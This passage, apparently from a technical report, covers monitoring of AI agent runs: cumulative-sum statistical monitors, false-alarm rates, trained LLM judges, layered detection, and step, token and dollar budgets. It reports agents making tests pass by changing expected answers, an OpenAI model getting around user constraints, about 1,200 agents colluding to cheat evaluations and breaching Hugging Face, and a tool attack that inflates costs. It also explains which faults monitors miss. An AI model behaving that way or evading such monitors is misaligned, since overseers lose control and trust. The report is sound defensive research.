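A predictor then estimates the numbers for the next step from those of the steps so far. Dubey used an echo-state network, which mixes each new step with a fading memory of earlier ones through fixed random connections. Training adjusts only the last layer, in a single calculation. It took 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 for a conventional recurrent network.

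When the next step arrives, the monitor compares it with the prediction. It divides the error in each number by the usual error for that number on healthy runs, squares the result, and keeps the largest value in the channel as the surprise. For example, if the predicted duration is usually off by 2 seconds and this time is off by 6, the ratio is 3 and its square is 9. The monitor averages the surprise over several networks with different random connections, then rescales it to a score z. An ordinary healthy step has a z of about 0, and each unit above that is one standard deviation (a measure of normal variation).

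The monitor keeps a running total of these scores for each channel and uses the largest of the three totals as the run's current score. Dubey keeps the channels separate because a change in the four uncertainty numbers would barely show in an average over all 43 numbers. In simulated runs, keeping separate totals mattered more than the choice of predictor. A conventional recurrent network with the same separate totals did better than the echo-state network.

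The last part is the threshold, which Dubey sets by applying the monitor to healthy runs not used in training and recording the highest score each one reaches. Only a chosen share of these runs exceed the threshold. With 100 runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, it lies just above the 95th-lowest maximum. Preparing a step's numbers takes about 0.7 milliseconds and scoring the step takes about 0.2, so the monitor can check every step of a run with almost no delay.

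### Adding up small surprises

The running total is a cumulative sum, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting changes in a series of measurements. After step t, it is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

where k is an allowance subtracted at every step. Healthy scores vary around 0, so subtracting k keeps pulling the sum down, and the maximum stops it from going below 0. If the scores stay above k, the sum rises. The table uses k = 0.5 and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 5.

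| Step | z, healthy run | Sum | z, faulty run | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 6 (alarm) |

A rule that fires only when a single z exceeds 3 would never fire on the faulty run, because no step's z is that high. The healthy run has one score of 1.2, after which the sum soon returns to 0.

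The cumulative sum detects large, sudden faults more slowly than the single-step rule. If z jumps to 4 and stays there, the single-step rule fires at once, while the sum reaches 3.5 and needs a second step. Smaller faults take longer to detect. If z stays at 1, the alarm comes at step 11, and a fault that keeps z below k never raises an alarm. Dubey found that none of the monitors based on step-by-step surprise could detect an agent drifting slowly from its goal, because each step followed predictably from the one before.

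### Which faults the monitor detected

Dubey's collection has 2,823 runs in 25 data sets. The preprint is inconsistent about how many runs used real tools, giving 770 in one passage and all of them in another. The agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, all well behind the current generation. In the main tests, Dubey introduced faults deliberately, so the step where each run went wrong is known. The table shows how detection varied across nine data sets, not all of which contained every fault.

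| Fault | Share of faulty runs detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| Cascading tool errors | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine data sets |
| Change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of five data sets |
| Malformed data in a tool's result | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document returned | 0% to 20% |

The monitor measures what the agent does, which changes when the agent loops or repeats errors. But an agent that receives the wrong document may carry on as it would with the right one. Dubey therefore added nine numbers describing the content of tool results, such as how closely a result matches the query. In a larger pooled test, detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58%, and detection of the other faults rose from 74% to 79%. The monitor still could not detect a false but plausible figure, because nothing in the telemetry shows that it is false.

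Detection also depends on how long a run continues after the fault, because the sum needs time to grow. Dubey compared the cumulative monitor with one that measures only how far the current step is from the healthy average. Over 1,002 runs with injected faults, the cumulative monitor's detection rate exceeded the other's by 9 percentage points when at most three steps followed the fault, 14 points with four to eight steps, and 40 points with nine or more.

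On matching tasks, the monitor caught 57% of faulty Qwen runs but only 38% of faulty Gemini runs, because the Gemini runs left less time to detect the fault. They typically ended four steps after the fault, compared with eight for Qwen. Among runs with similar time remaining, the rates were 56% and 53%.

Many failed agent runs end sooner than that after the fault. Dubey also tried the monitor on 1,882 runs from AFTraj-2K, another team's collection, where 61% of the failures ended within three steps of the fault. At a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 4.8% of all the failures, about what random alarms would achieve. It caught 51% of the failures with at least nine steps left. Runaway runs belong to this longer group by definition, so the method is better suited to stopping wasted spending than to catching failures that end soon after the fault.

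### Why a monitor has to be retrained for each agent

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring has 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so a monitor can rank runs well and still raise alarms at the wrong times. On AFTraj-2K, the monitor that caught 4.8% of failures had an AUROC of 0.745.

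Dubey trained a monitor on runs from an agent that used Qwen 2.5 7B, then applied it to an agent that used Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. The AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and 75% of healthy runs set off a false alarm. After Dubey retrained the monitor on healthy runs from the Llama agent, the AUROC rose to 0.885. The failed Llama runs did differ detectably from the healthy ones, but the first monitor had been trained on what was normal for a different agent.

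Smaller changes can have a similar effect. Dubey collected 30 runs with no injected faults at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Even with a healthy baseline from the same temperature, the monitor raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. Dubey concludes that the baseline must come from the exact configuration in use, including the tools and their usual response times.

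Refitting a statistical monitor takes seconds, but collecting new runs and confirming they were healthy takes much longer. An operator who switches to a new model has no reliable statistical monitor until that work is done. Loop rules and hard limits still work in the meantime because they don't depend on what is normal for the agent.

The 30 runs also show that unplanned failures can look different from injected ones. Eleven runs failed, and the monitors' AUROC on these failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, so failed runs tended to get lower scores than healthy ones. In seven of the eleven, the agent stopped without giving an answer, which probably produced few surprises to add up. A five-line check of whether the last step was empty or an unanswered tool call caught all seven, with no false alarms.

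### Testing the result directly

That check is one of many deterministic checks, which test a fixed condition and need no training or threshold. For tasks that ended in a calculated total, Dubey wrote one that recalculates the total from the tool results the agent received. Another tests whether the agent made every call the task required. The table compares these checks with the statistical monitor on the same runs.

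| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so the checks had an advantage on them. On 120 later runs with new tasks and unchanged checks, the recalculated total caught 54% of failures, and both checks together caught 93%. Neither raised a false alarm on the 64 healthy runs.

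A developer can write such checks only for a task with a known answer format and a known list of necessary calls, and an open-ended research question has neither. These two checks also need a finished answer to examine, which a runaway agent may never produce, so they can't replace a monitor that works during the run.

A third check does work during the run. It tests whether each tool result has one of the forms that the tool can return. It raised no alarms on 1,825 healthy runs, and it caught 46% of runs with corrupted context, 44% of looping runs, and none of the other injected faults. In 215 of the 218 runs it flagged, the alarm came within one step of the fault.

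### Training with other kinds of data

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026), another single-author preprint, also trains a model without examples of failure. The model compresses a sequence of steps into 128 numbers, then reconstructs the sequence from them. A large reconstruction error suggests that the steps don't fit together in a familiar way. The model also learns which sequences belong to which tasks, using runs from other tasks as mismatched examples, so it can flag a sensible sequence that doesn't match the task it was given.

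In a validation test, the F1 score was 0.75 with reconstruction alone, 0.82 with task matching alone and 0.92 with both. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of faulty runs detected), and its maximum is 1. Simpler methods that averaged all of a run's steps into one set of numbers scored at most 0.69, because a few bad steps barely change the average.

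Most of these faults were artificial. Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good runs, and chose the alarm threshold using examples made the same way. The model detected 86% of failures in one outside collection and 92% in another, but neither contained healthy runs, so these results don't measure false alarms. F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more. This is a serious weakness for detecting runaway runs, which can last hundreds of steps.

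An operator who records how each run ended can also train a monitor on the failed runs. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained one on about 44,000 recorded runs from four benchmarks, each labelled only as a success or a failure. After each step, the monitor estimates the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. The researchers set the alarm threshold to allow false alarms on 10% of successful runs. On new runs, the false-alarm rate was roughly 7% to 13%, and the average detection rate ranged from 56% on website tasks to 93% on customer-service tasks.

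Predicting failure further ahead saves more money but misses more failures. On the customer-service tasks, a monitor that predicted failure within three steps caught nearly every failed run, but with only about 17% of the run left on average. A monitor that predicted failure at any later point caught 88% of failed runs, with 55% of the run left.

Huang and colleagues compared PrefixGuard with three methods trained only on successful runs. Two of them caught between 8% and 56% of failures, depending on the benchmark. The third caught every failure on three benchmarks, but only just before the run ended. The comparison doesn't show that training only on successful runs caused these results, because the three methods received only the tool's name and status at each step, while PrefixGuard also received the step's text.

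Another baseline helps separate the two explanations because it learned from failures but, like the one-class methods, received only tool names and statuses. On the website tasks, it scored 0.48 for ranking imminent failures, compared with 0.44 for the best one-class method, 0.84 for PrefixGuard and about 0.30 for chance. Most of PrefixGuard's gain on that benchmark therefore seems to come from recording more about each step.

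Outcome labels also have drawbacks. Every task in the PrefixGuard tests also appeared in the training data, so the monitor may have relied partly on recognising tasks that agents usually fail. The researchers did not test it on new tasks or new agents. They also found that 21 of 265 successful runs in a set of retail tasks had broken at least one of five rules on tool use, behaviour that a monitor trained on outcomes would learn to treat as healthy.

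### How false alarms add up over a run

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it raises one on 0.1% of healthy steps, and the steps are independent. The chance that a healthy run gets through 500 steps without a false alarm is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so about 39% of these runs would be interrupted at least once.

The usual way of setting a cumulative sum can hide this. SAS, which makes statistical software, describes choosing the threshold and the allowance by the average number of measurements before an alarm, which should be large when nothing is wrong and small after a change. An average of 1,000 healthy steps between false alarms corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per step, and so to the same 39%.

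One solution, called a Bonferroni correction, is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks. Keeping the chance of any false alarm over 500 steps below 5% would mean allowing each step a 0.01% chance. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* tested this correction on monitors that look for changes in a machine-learning system's input data.

The correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made the monitors less sensitive to real changes. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that without some control on false alarms, engineers start to ignore the alerts or switch them off. The correction also requires knowing the number of checks in advance, but nobody knows how many steps an agent will take.

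### Controlling the error for a whole run

Dubey's threshold avoids this problem by evaluating each run as a whole. A run sets off an alarm if and only if its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the monitor needs only the distribution of highest scores among healthy runs. The calculation doesn't assume that steps are independent or that the run's length is known.

Huang and colleagues use a version with a small correction for sample size. With n healthy runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, they sort the highest scores from each run and set the threshold just above the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Their customer-service data had 718 healthy runs, so a 10% rate puts the threshold just above the 648th score. The guarantee holds on average over possible samples, so the actual rate can exceed 10% for a particular sample. It also assumes that future runs resemble the earlier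 ones, and Dubey's transfer test shows how badly a monitor can perform when they don't.

A limit on the overall false-alarm rate can still leave long runs with far more false alarms than short ones. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 20-step run has a 2% chance of at least one, and a 500-step run has a 39% chance. If 95% of healthy runs have 20 steps and the rest have 500, the overall rate is just under 4%. The monitor would meet a 5% limit while interrupting about two in five of the long runs. An operator can reduce this problem by setting separate thresholds for short and long types of task.

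A sequential test takes a different approach, by weighing the evidence after each step in a way that allows for repeated checking. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply one to agents. A separate model scores each step, and the test calculates

M_t = (probability of the scores so far if the run will fail) / (probability of the same scores if it will succeed)

The ratio starts at 1. If each new score is twice as likely in a failing run as in a successful one, the ratio doubles at every step and reaches 32 after five steps. A score that is more typical of success lowers the ratio.

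In a healthy run, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and its expected value stays at 1 however many steps there are. A gambler who starts with $1 and stops on reaching $20 can succeed at most 5% of the time, since a higher chance would make the average result more than $1. Likewise, the ratio for a healthy run has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This result, called Ville's inequality, gives a threshold of 1/α for any permitted false-alarm rate α.

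In practice, nobody knows the two probabilities, so the researchers estimate them from past runs. They need failed runs as well as successful ones, so this is no longer one-class detection. Because estimation errors can break the guarantee, Sadhuka and colleagues replace 1/α with a threshold based on the highest ratios that successful runs reached.

On one set of question-answering tasks with a permitted rate of 40%, the test caught 78% of failures, with false alarms on 31% of successful runs. Applying the same kind of threshold directly to the step scores caught 36% of failures, with false alarms on 12% of successful runs. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping runs early saved 16% of the tokens but reduced the share of correct answers from 57% to 49%.

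*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from the more complex sequential test. It compared the test with a single threshold on the step scores, using mathematics answers and harmful conversations rather than agents with tools. The single threshold performed about as well and raised alarms earlier. A version of the sequential test that relied on estimated probabilities exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate in some settings.

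The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of test. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors caught over 90% of wrong answers when they used scores from a model trained to assess mathematical steps, and about half when they used the answering model's own confidence. An operator will therefore usually gain more from better measurements than from a more sophisticated test.

Predicting a run's final outcome involves the same tradeoff between saving computation and avoiding mistakes. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a predictor that stops a run once its confidence in either success or failure reaches a threshold. Lowering that threshold to 80% roughly doubled the computation saved, but only about three quarters of the predictions for the stopped runs were then correct.

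### How many alarms are real

If failures are rare, most alarms can be false even with the right false-alarm rate for a whole run. Suppose 1% of runs fail and a monitor has the rates from Dubey's comparison, catching 54% of failures and raising false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 fail and the monitor catches 54 of them. It also raises alarms on 1,683 of the 9,900 healthy runs, so only about 3% of its 1,737 alarms are real.

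Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits the software's usefulness. The same is true of Dubey's monitor. If it caught every failure at its current false-alarm rate, only about 6% of its alarms would be real.

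Test data with many failures can make a monitor's alarms look more reliable than they would be when failures are rare. Advani's test set had nearly as many faulty runs as healthy ones, and 94% of the alarms were correct. The published figures imply false alarms on about 5% of healthy runs. If only 1% of runs were faulty, about 16% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

For half the alarms to be real at Dubey's detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 17% to about 0.55%. Small tests can't establish a rate that low. Dubey's deterministic checks raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, but their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. The check on the form of tool results raised no alarms in 1,825 runs, which puts its upper limit at about 0.16%.

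Sadhuka and colleagues give a formula for the minimum number of healthy runs needed to set a threshold with a given false-alarm rate and confidence. A rate of 0.55% at 95% confidence requires about 550 runs. With only that many, the threshold has to be the highest score among them, so one unusual healthy run could make the monitor miss many failures. An operator would also need a new set of healthy runs each time the model changes.

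## Language models as monitors, and detection in layers

An agent asked to fix a failing test can make it pass by changing the answer the test expects. The run may use a normal number of tokens and calls, with no errors and no repetition. A monitor has to compare the agent's edit with the user's request to find the fault. Loop rules and statistical alarms can't make that comparison, because they work from counts, timings and rough measures of text.

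Developers therefore also use language models as monitors. The model, which researchers call a judge, reads the record of a run and decides whether something has gone wrong. A judge can catch errors in meaning that other monitors miss, but every check requires a model call, and judges also make mistakes.

### Teaching a model to find the first wrong step

Training a judge takes many examples of runs that went wrong at a known step, and such examples are scarce. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made them by inserting a fault into each of 34,436 correct runs on 13 tasks, in areas such as mathematics, programming and web navigation. They usually avoided placing the fault at an early step. A strong language model then wrote the rest of the run as if the agent had carried on from there.

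Because the researchers chose the step, they knew where each run went wrong without asking anyone to label it. The method produced 31,742 usable faulty runs, which they paired with the original runs. Human reviewers checked 500 examples and agreed with the recorded step in 94.5% of them.

The faults fall into three groups of about equal size:

- The agent reasons wrongly or misuses a tool, and the task fails.
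- The agent completes the task but adds loops or detours.
- The agent keeps working when the task is impossible or already finished.

About two thirds of the faulty runs therefore involve wasted work, which makes the collection unusually relevant to runaway runs.

The judge has to decide whether a run is normal and, if not, give the number of the first faulty step. Liu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and compared it with four models given instructions but no special training. The F1 column averages the scores for normal and faulty runs. A fault counts as located only if the step number is right and the judge's description of the error overlaps with the recorded one.

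| Judge | F1 | Faults located |
|---|---|---|
| TrajAD (Qwen3-4B, trained) | 0.818 | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.704 | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.679 | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.642 | 9.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.307 | 3.3% |

The untrained models were fairly good at detecting that something was wrong but very poor at locating it. Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models can't locate errors "regardless of model scale", but the largest model they tested has only 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well a current frontier model would do. The requirement for overlapping descriptions may also favour the trained judge, which had seen thousands of descriptions in the expected wording.

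In the training data's faulty runs, a different model wrote everything after the fault. A trained judge could therefore also score well partly by noticing the change of writer, which doesn't occur in real faults.

In another test, the researchers trained the judge without any tasks in which an agent acts in a simulated physical environment, then tested it on those tasks. It detected faults almost as well as with full training (F1 of 0.831, against 0.838), but the share of faults it located fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. This test doesn't settle the doubt about the change of writer, because the researchers made the new faults in the same way.

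### Judging a run before it ends

TrajAD was tested on complete runs, but a judge meant to save money has to decide while a run is still in progress. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to do this. After every step, it reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that names the faulty step and the agent responsible. It looks for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the failed run succeed.

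The researchers also built AFTraj-2K, the collection on which Dubey's statistical monitor caught only 4.8% of failures. It has 1,158 healthy runs and 1,114 failed ones, from teams of agents that wrote code, solved mathematics problems or answered research questions. Some failures came from inserted faults. For natural failures, the researchers used five calls to GPT-5.4 to propose the decisive step and three more to check each proposal, so the step treated as correct in those runs is a model's judgment.

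Training began with pairs of partial runs that differed by one step. In each pair, one run ended just before the decisive error, where the judge should let the agent continue, and the other included the error, where the judge should raise an alarm. A second stage rewarded the judge for naming a step close to the true one. On the team's main measure, which combines finding failures with naming the exact step, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 21.05 out of 100, and the trained version, AgentForesight-7B, scored 66.44. The best of the large commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 46.56.

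The table breaks these scores into counts of runs. Some of the counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Failed runs flagged (of 163) | Flagged at the exact step | Healthy runs flagged (of 169) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 125 | 97 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 142 | 88 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 144 | 62 | 145 |

The large models flagged more of the failed runs, but they also flagged many healthy ones, so some of their correct alarms were probably luck. The main benefit of training was a much lower false-alarm rate.

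Repeated checking explains much of the difference. Runs in the collection average 11.5 turns, so if every check were equally likely to raise a false alarm, a rate of only about 5% per check would lead DeepSeek-V4-Pro to flag 43% of healthy runs. On the same assumption, AgentForesight-7B's rate is about 0.2% per check, which would still interrupt about 65% of healthy runs that lasted 500 steps.

The false-alarm rate may also be higher in ordinary use, because the researchers counted a run as healthy only if it had no tool errors and every turn stayed on its sub-goal. Real agents often make a mistake and then fix it. In three of the four false alarms, an agent checking an answer had briefly marked it as wrong before correcting itself.

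Performance also varied by type of task. AgentForesight-7B scored 77 on mathematics and 79 on coding but only 49 on the research questions, which are the closest to open-ended agent tasks. On Who&When, another team's benchmark, it named the right step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. Who&When contains only failed runs, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

Long runs also pose a practical problem, because the judge was trained on prompts of at most 8,192 tokens. An agent that starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step exceeds that length at its eighth call. Using such a judge on runs of hundreds of steps would require training it on much longer inputs or giving it a summary, which could leave out the step that matters.

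### Where judges and statistical monitors differ

Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, without special training, as a judge on 161 prompts drawn from recorded runs. It detected 54.8% of failures and raised false alarms on 5.2% of healthy cases. Because the sample is small, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 65%, and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 13%.

The judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted context. On the same data, the statistical monitor caught every case of corrupted context. This suggests that each method can catch failures the other misses.

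The pattern comes from a single data set, though. In Dubey's other data sets, the statistical monitor was often weak at detecting corrupted content but caught most abrupt changes of goal. An operator would need to test both methods on their own agent's failures before deciding which to rely on for each kind of failure.

A system with two monitors can raise an alarm when either one flags a run, or only when both do. The table adds Dubey's judge to the earlier example of 10,000 runs with a 1% failure rate, assuming the two monitors' errors are independent. Their error rates come from different runs, so the results are only an illustration.

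| Alarm raised by | Failures caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor alone | 54 | 1,683 | 3% |
| Judge alone | 55 | 515 | 10% |
| Either one | 79 | 2,110 | 4% |
| Both together | 30 | 88 | 25% |

Requiring both monitors to agree makes each alarm far more believable but misses most failures. If the monitors catch different faults, the number caught would be even lower than 30. Accepting an alarm from either monitor catches the most failures but gives staff more than 2,000 false alarms. The choice depends on what an alarm triggers, since wrongly pausing a run does more harm than adding an unnecessary note to a log.

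### What a judge costs

A judge that reads every step roughly doubles the number of model calls. A layered system makes fewer calls by using a detector that takes little compute to choose which steps the judge reads. If the detector flags 5% of steps, a 100-step run needs 5 extra calls instead of 100.

The saving in money can be much smaller than the saving in calls, because a judge that reads the whole history processes a long prompt each time. In the earlier pricing example, 100 agent calls cost $6.31 with caching. Suppose a judge with the same prices reads the full history at calls 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. It reads 305,000 tokens in total, which cost $3.05 if none are cached. The 5% increase in calls therefore adds 48% to the bill.

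A judge that ran at every step could keep its own cache warm and would cost about as much as the agent, another $6.31. Judging only 5% of steps therefore saves only about half the judge's cost. Using a cheaper model helps more. At a tenth of the price per token, the five readings would add about 5% to the bill.

Layering also limits what the judge can find. If the lightweight detector flags nothing, the judge never reads the run, and lightweight detectors tend to miss semantic faults. Dubey tested this in a simulation where a statistical monitor decided when to call the judge. When the judge was assumed to detect 90% of failures, the layered system caught 82% as many failures as judging every step. With the judge's measured rates, the system still needed only 6% as many calls, but it caught just 43% as many failures.

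One remedy is to run the judge at fixed intervals as well as on flagged steps. Liu and colleagues designed TrajAD to check runs at a fixed interval. A review every 20 steps would add another 5% to the number of calls. A run that changed its goal without any visible disturbance would then continue for at most 20 steps before the judge reviewed it, though the judge might still miss the fault.

Reviews also take time. In tests by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, AgentForesight-7B took about one second per check on a data-centre graphics processor, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro took nearly 26 seconds through its provider's service. If the agent had to wait for a check after each of 100 steps, AgentForesight-7B would add less than two minutes to the run and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would add about 43 minutes.

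### A layered service that works in the background

Many operators avoid the wait by running the monitor asynchronously, which means the agent continues while the monitor works. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a commercial service that works this way and analyses records from customers' agents in layers.

Statistical methods and small machine-learning models first screen all traffic for unusual sessions. A more expensive analysis of the flagged sessions then produces a verdict and an explanation in ordinary language. A further layer examines individual tool calls, including their parameters and the state of the run at the time. Most sessions go through only the first layer, which keeps the cost down.

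Suppose an agent normally makes 10 calls to a customer database, then makes 300 in one session. The first layer could flag the session for its volume alone. The second could check whether the user had asked for a report on every customer, which would explain the calls. If the user had not, the third could find that the agent had requested the same page repeatedly. This example is invented, but the service lists infinite loops, repeated retries and runaway token use among its targets.

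The service reads OpenTelemetry logs and requires customers to record prompts and responses. Customers must request access, and their agents must be built with Google's development kit, run on Google's platform, and have their logs in the United States. Google Cloud gives no detection or false-alarm rates in the overview, so outsiders can't compare the service with the judges in published tests.

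Findings appear in Google's security dashboard. The overview doesn't describe any way to block a run, so the agent keeps working until a person or another program responds.

The cost of that delay depends on how fast the agent is spending. If the agent from the pricing example runs without caching at four steps a minute, and someone stops it ten minutes after its 100th call, those ten minutes add 40 calls and about $49 in input costs, nearly as much as the first 100 calls together. It may be impossible to take back a message or payment the agent sends in that time, so tools with outside effects still need a check before each call.

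### Judging sequences of actions

Many checks on agents assess one action at a time, so they can miss steps that are harmless individually but add up to something the user would have refused. OpenAI ran into this problem with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The company says in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that it paused internal access after the model took unwanted actions that its existing evaluations had not covered.

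Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitoring system that reviews the whole run as it develops, looking for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. This system can pause the session, unlike Google's service as described in its overview. It then alerts the user, who can inspect the run and let it continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It published no detection or false-alarm rates. The model didn't always attempt the same action again in the recreated situations, so the test can't show exactly which past incidents the safeguards would have stopped. OpenAI made the first version cautious and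 has since tuned it to interrupt users less often.

Reading a whole run still isn't enough when the activity is spread over many runs. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, before its agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July, but OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Outside investigators later reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts to establish how about 1,200 agents had worked together, as SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports.

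A monitor can look for such links by grouping telemetry from different runs, for example by user, tool or outside address. If 500 runs each contact the same unfamiliar address once, no single run looks unusual, but a count for that address would stand out. The records must name users, tools and addresses consistently and be stored where one monitor can read them all. Someone must also have the authority to stop a whole group of runs, because pausing one would leave the other 499 running.

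## How a hard budget is enforced

Unlike an alert, a hard budget works even if nobody is watching. How reliably it limits usage depends on what the software counts, when it checks the count, and whether agents that use the same budget share a count.

### What each unit leaves unbounded

Every unit lets something else grow.

| Unit | What a limit holds down | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Passes through the loop | The cost and length of each step |
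| Model calls | Requests to the model | The size of each request, and retries inside one call |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | The bill, because token prices differ, and fees for paid tools |
| Money | Charges the software knows about | Work without a price, such as commands on the operator's own machine |
| Wall time | How long the run lasts | The rate of spending, especially with parallel sub-agents |
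| Processor time | Computing done by commands | Model charges, and time spent waiting |
| Memory | The most a program holds at once | How long the program runs |

A dollar limit comes closest to capping what the owner stands to lose, but the software needs every price to enforce it. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that tracks tokens, tool calls and dollars and stops a run once the budget for any of them runs out. The library doesn't include model prices, so the developer's program has to enter each charge in dollars. If it enters nothing, the dollar limit never takes effect. An early version also let runs continue after the dollar budget had run out, a bug that the next version fixed.

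Tokens are easier to count, but they don't all cost the same. The examples in this section use the earlier input prices ($10 per million tokens, or $1 from the cache) and an output price of $50 per million tokens. At these prices, a budget of one million tokens could cost from about $1 to $50. Zhang and colleagues designed one of their attacks to exploit this difference. The malicious tool prompts the model to write detailed analyses and repeated summaries, which increases the number of expensive output tokens.

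A limit on model calls can miss retries. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that manages agents much as an operating system manages programs. The runtime counts a request from an agent as one call even if the software has to contact the provider more than once. In 12 test runs, 189 calls took 195 attempts. The gap was small, but it would widen during an outage, and a failed attempt may still cost money.

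A time limit works well against a loop that nobody notices. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, recount a secondhand report of two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. That averages about $3 a minute, so a one-hour limit would have kept the bill to about $180 if spending was steady. The same limit would protect much less against a run that started 100 sub-agents at once.

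Processor time and memory matter mainly for the commands an agent runs. A command that waits for a server uses almost no processor time, so only a limit on wall time will end it. Unlike the other units, memory can be released by a program after use, so its limit applies to the peak rather than to a running total.

Operators therefore set several limits together. Ye and Tan propose a contract for each agent that lists a maximum duration and a budget for every resource, for example 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds and $5.00. The run ends as soon as it reaches any one of these limits. They measure how close a run is to stopping by the largest fraction used of any limit. A run that has used 30% of its tokens, 50% of its time and 90% of its calls counts as 90% used, whereas an average would give 57% and understate how close it is to stopping.

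### Step caps in common frameworks

Step caps are the most common of these limits because they don't require a price list or token count. Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks and reported that all of them had a built-in cap on iterations and none had a cost budget. However, Khan lists spending controls for Amazon Bedrock, one of the eight.

Frameworks use different names for their caps and count different things toward them. LangChain has max_iterations, LangGraph has recursion_limit, CrewAI has max_iter, and the OpenAI Agents SDK and AutoGen each have a max_turns. In Khan's tests, a recursion_limit of 16 allowed at most 8 agent steps, because LangGraph counts the model call and the tool call separately. A developer who moves an agent to another framework and keeps the same number could halve or double the real limit.

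Even with a consistent definition of a step, ten steps can cost anywhere from cents to tens of dollars. In the earlier pricing example, the first ten calls of a run cost $0.65 without caching and $0.19 with it. If the context has already grown to 800,000 tokens, the next ten calls cost about $80 without caching and about $8 with it.

Khan measured this gap with an agent that keeps retrying after an error. The table shows the average cost of a run on two older, inexpensive models under each framework's cap.

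| Step cap | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, recursion_limit 20 | $0.0064 | $0.0476 |
| CrewAI, max_iter 5 | $0.0043 | $0.0753 |
| AutoGen, max_turns 4 | $0.0017 | $0.0490 |

AutoGen's cap ended the runs on both models, but the runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 cost 28 times as much as those on the other model. The CrewAI agent finished before reaching its cap, so the cap did not limit its spending.

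A step cap can also fail because the run never reaches it. With a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, CrewAI completed none of its ten runs. The model sometimes wrote tool calls with a misplaced bracket, and the framework used up its internal retries before reaching the cap.

Some systems count larger units, which makes resource use even harder to predict. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gives a model a budget of "workers" to assign to a problem. A worker is a single model call on text benchmarks, but on a programming benchmark it is an agent with its own command line, which makes many model calls even for a simple task. Ten workers could therefore make ten calls on a text benchmark and hundreds on the programming benchmark.

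### Checking after a call or before it

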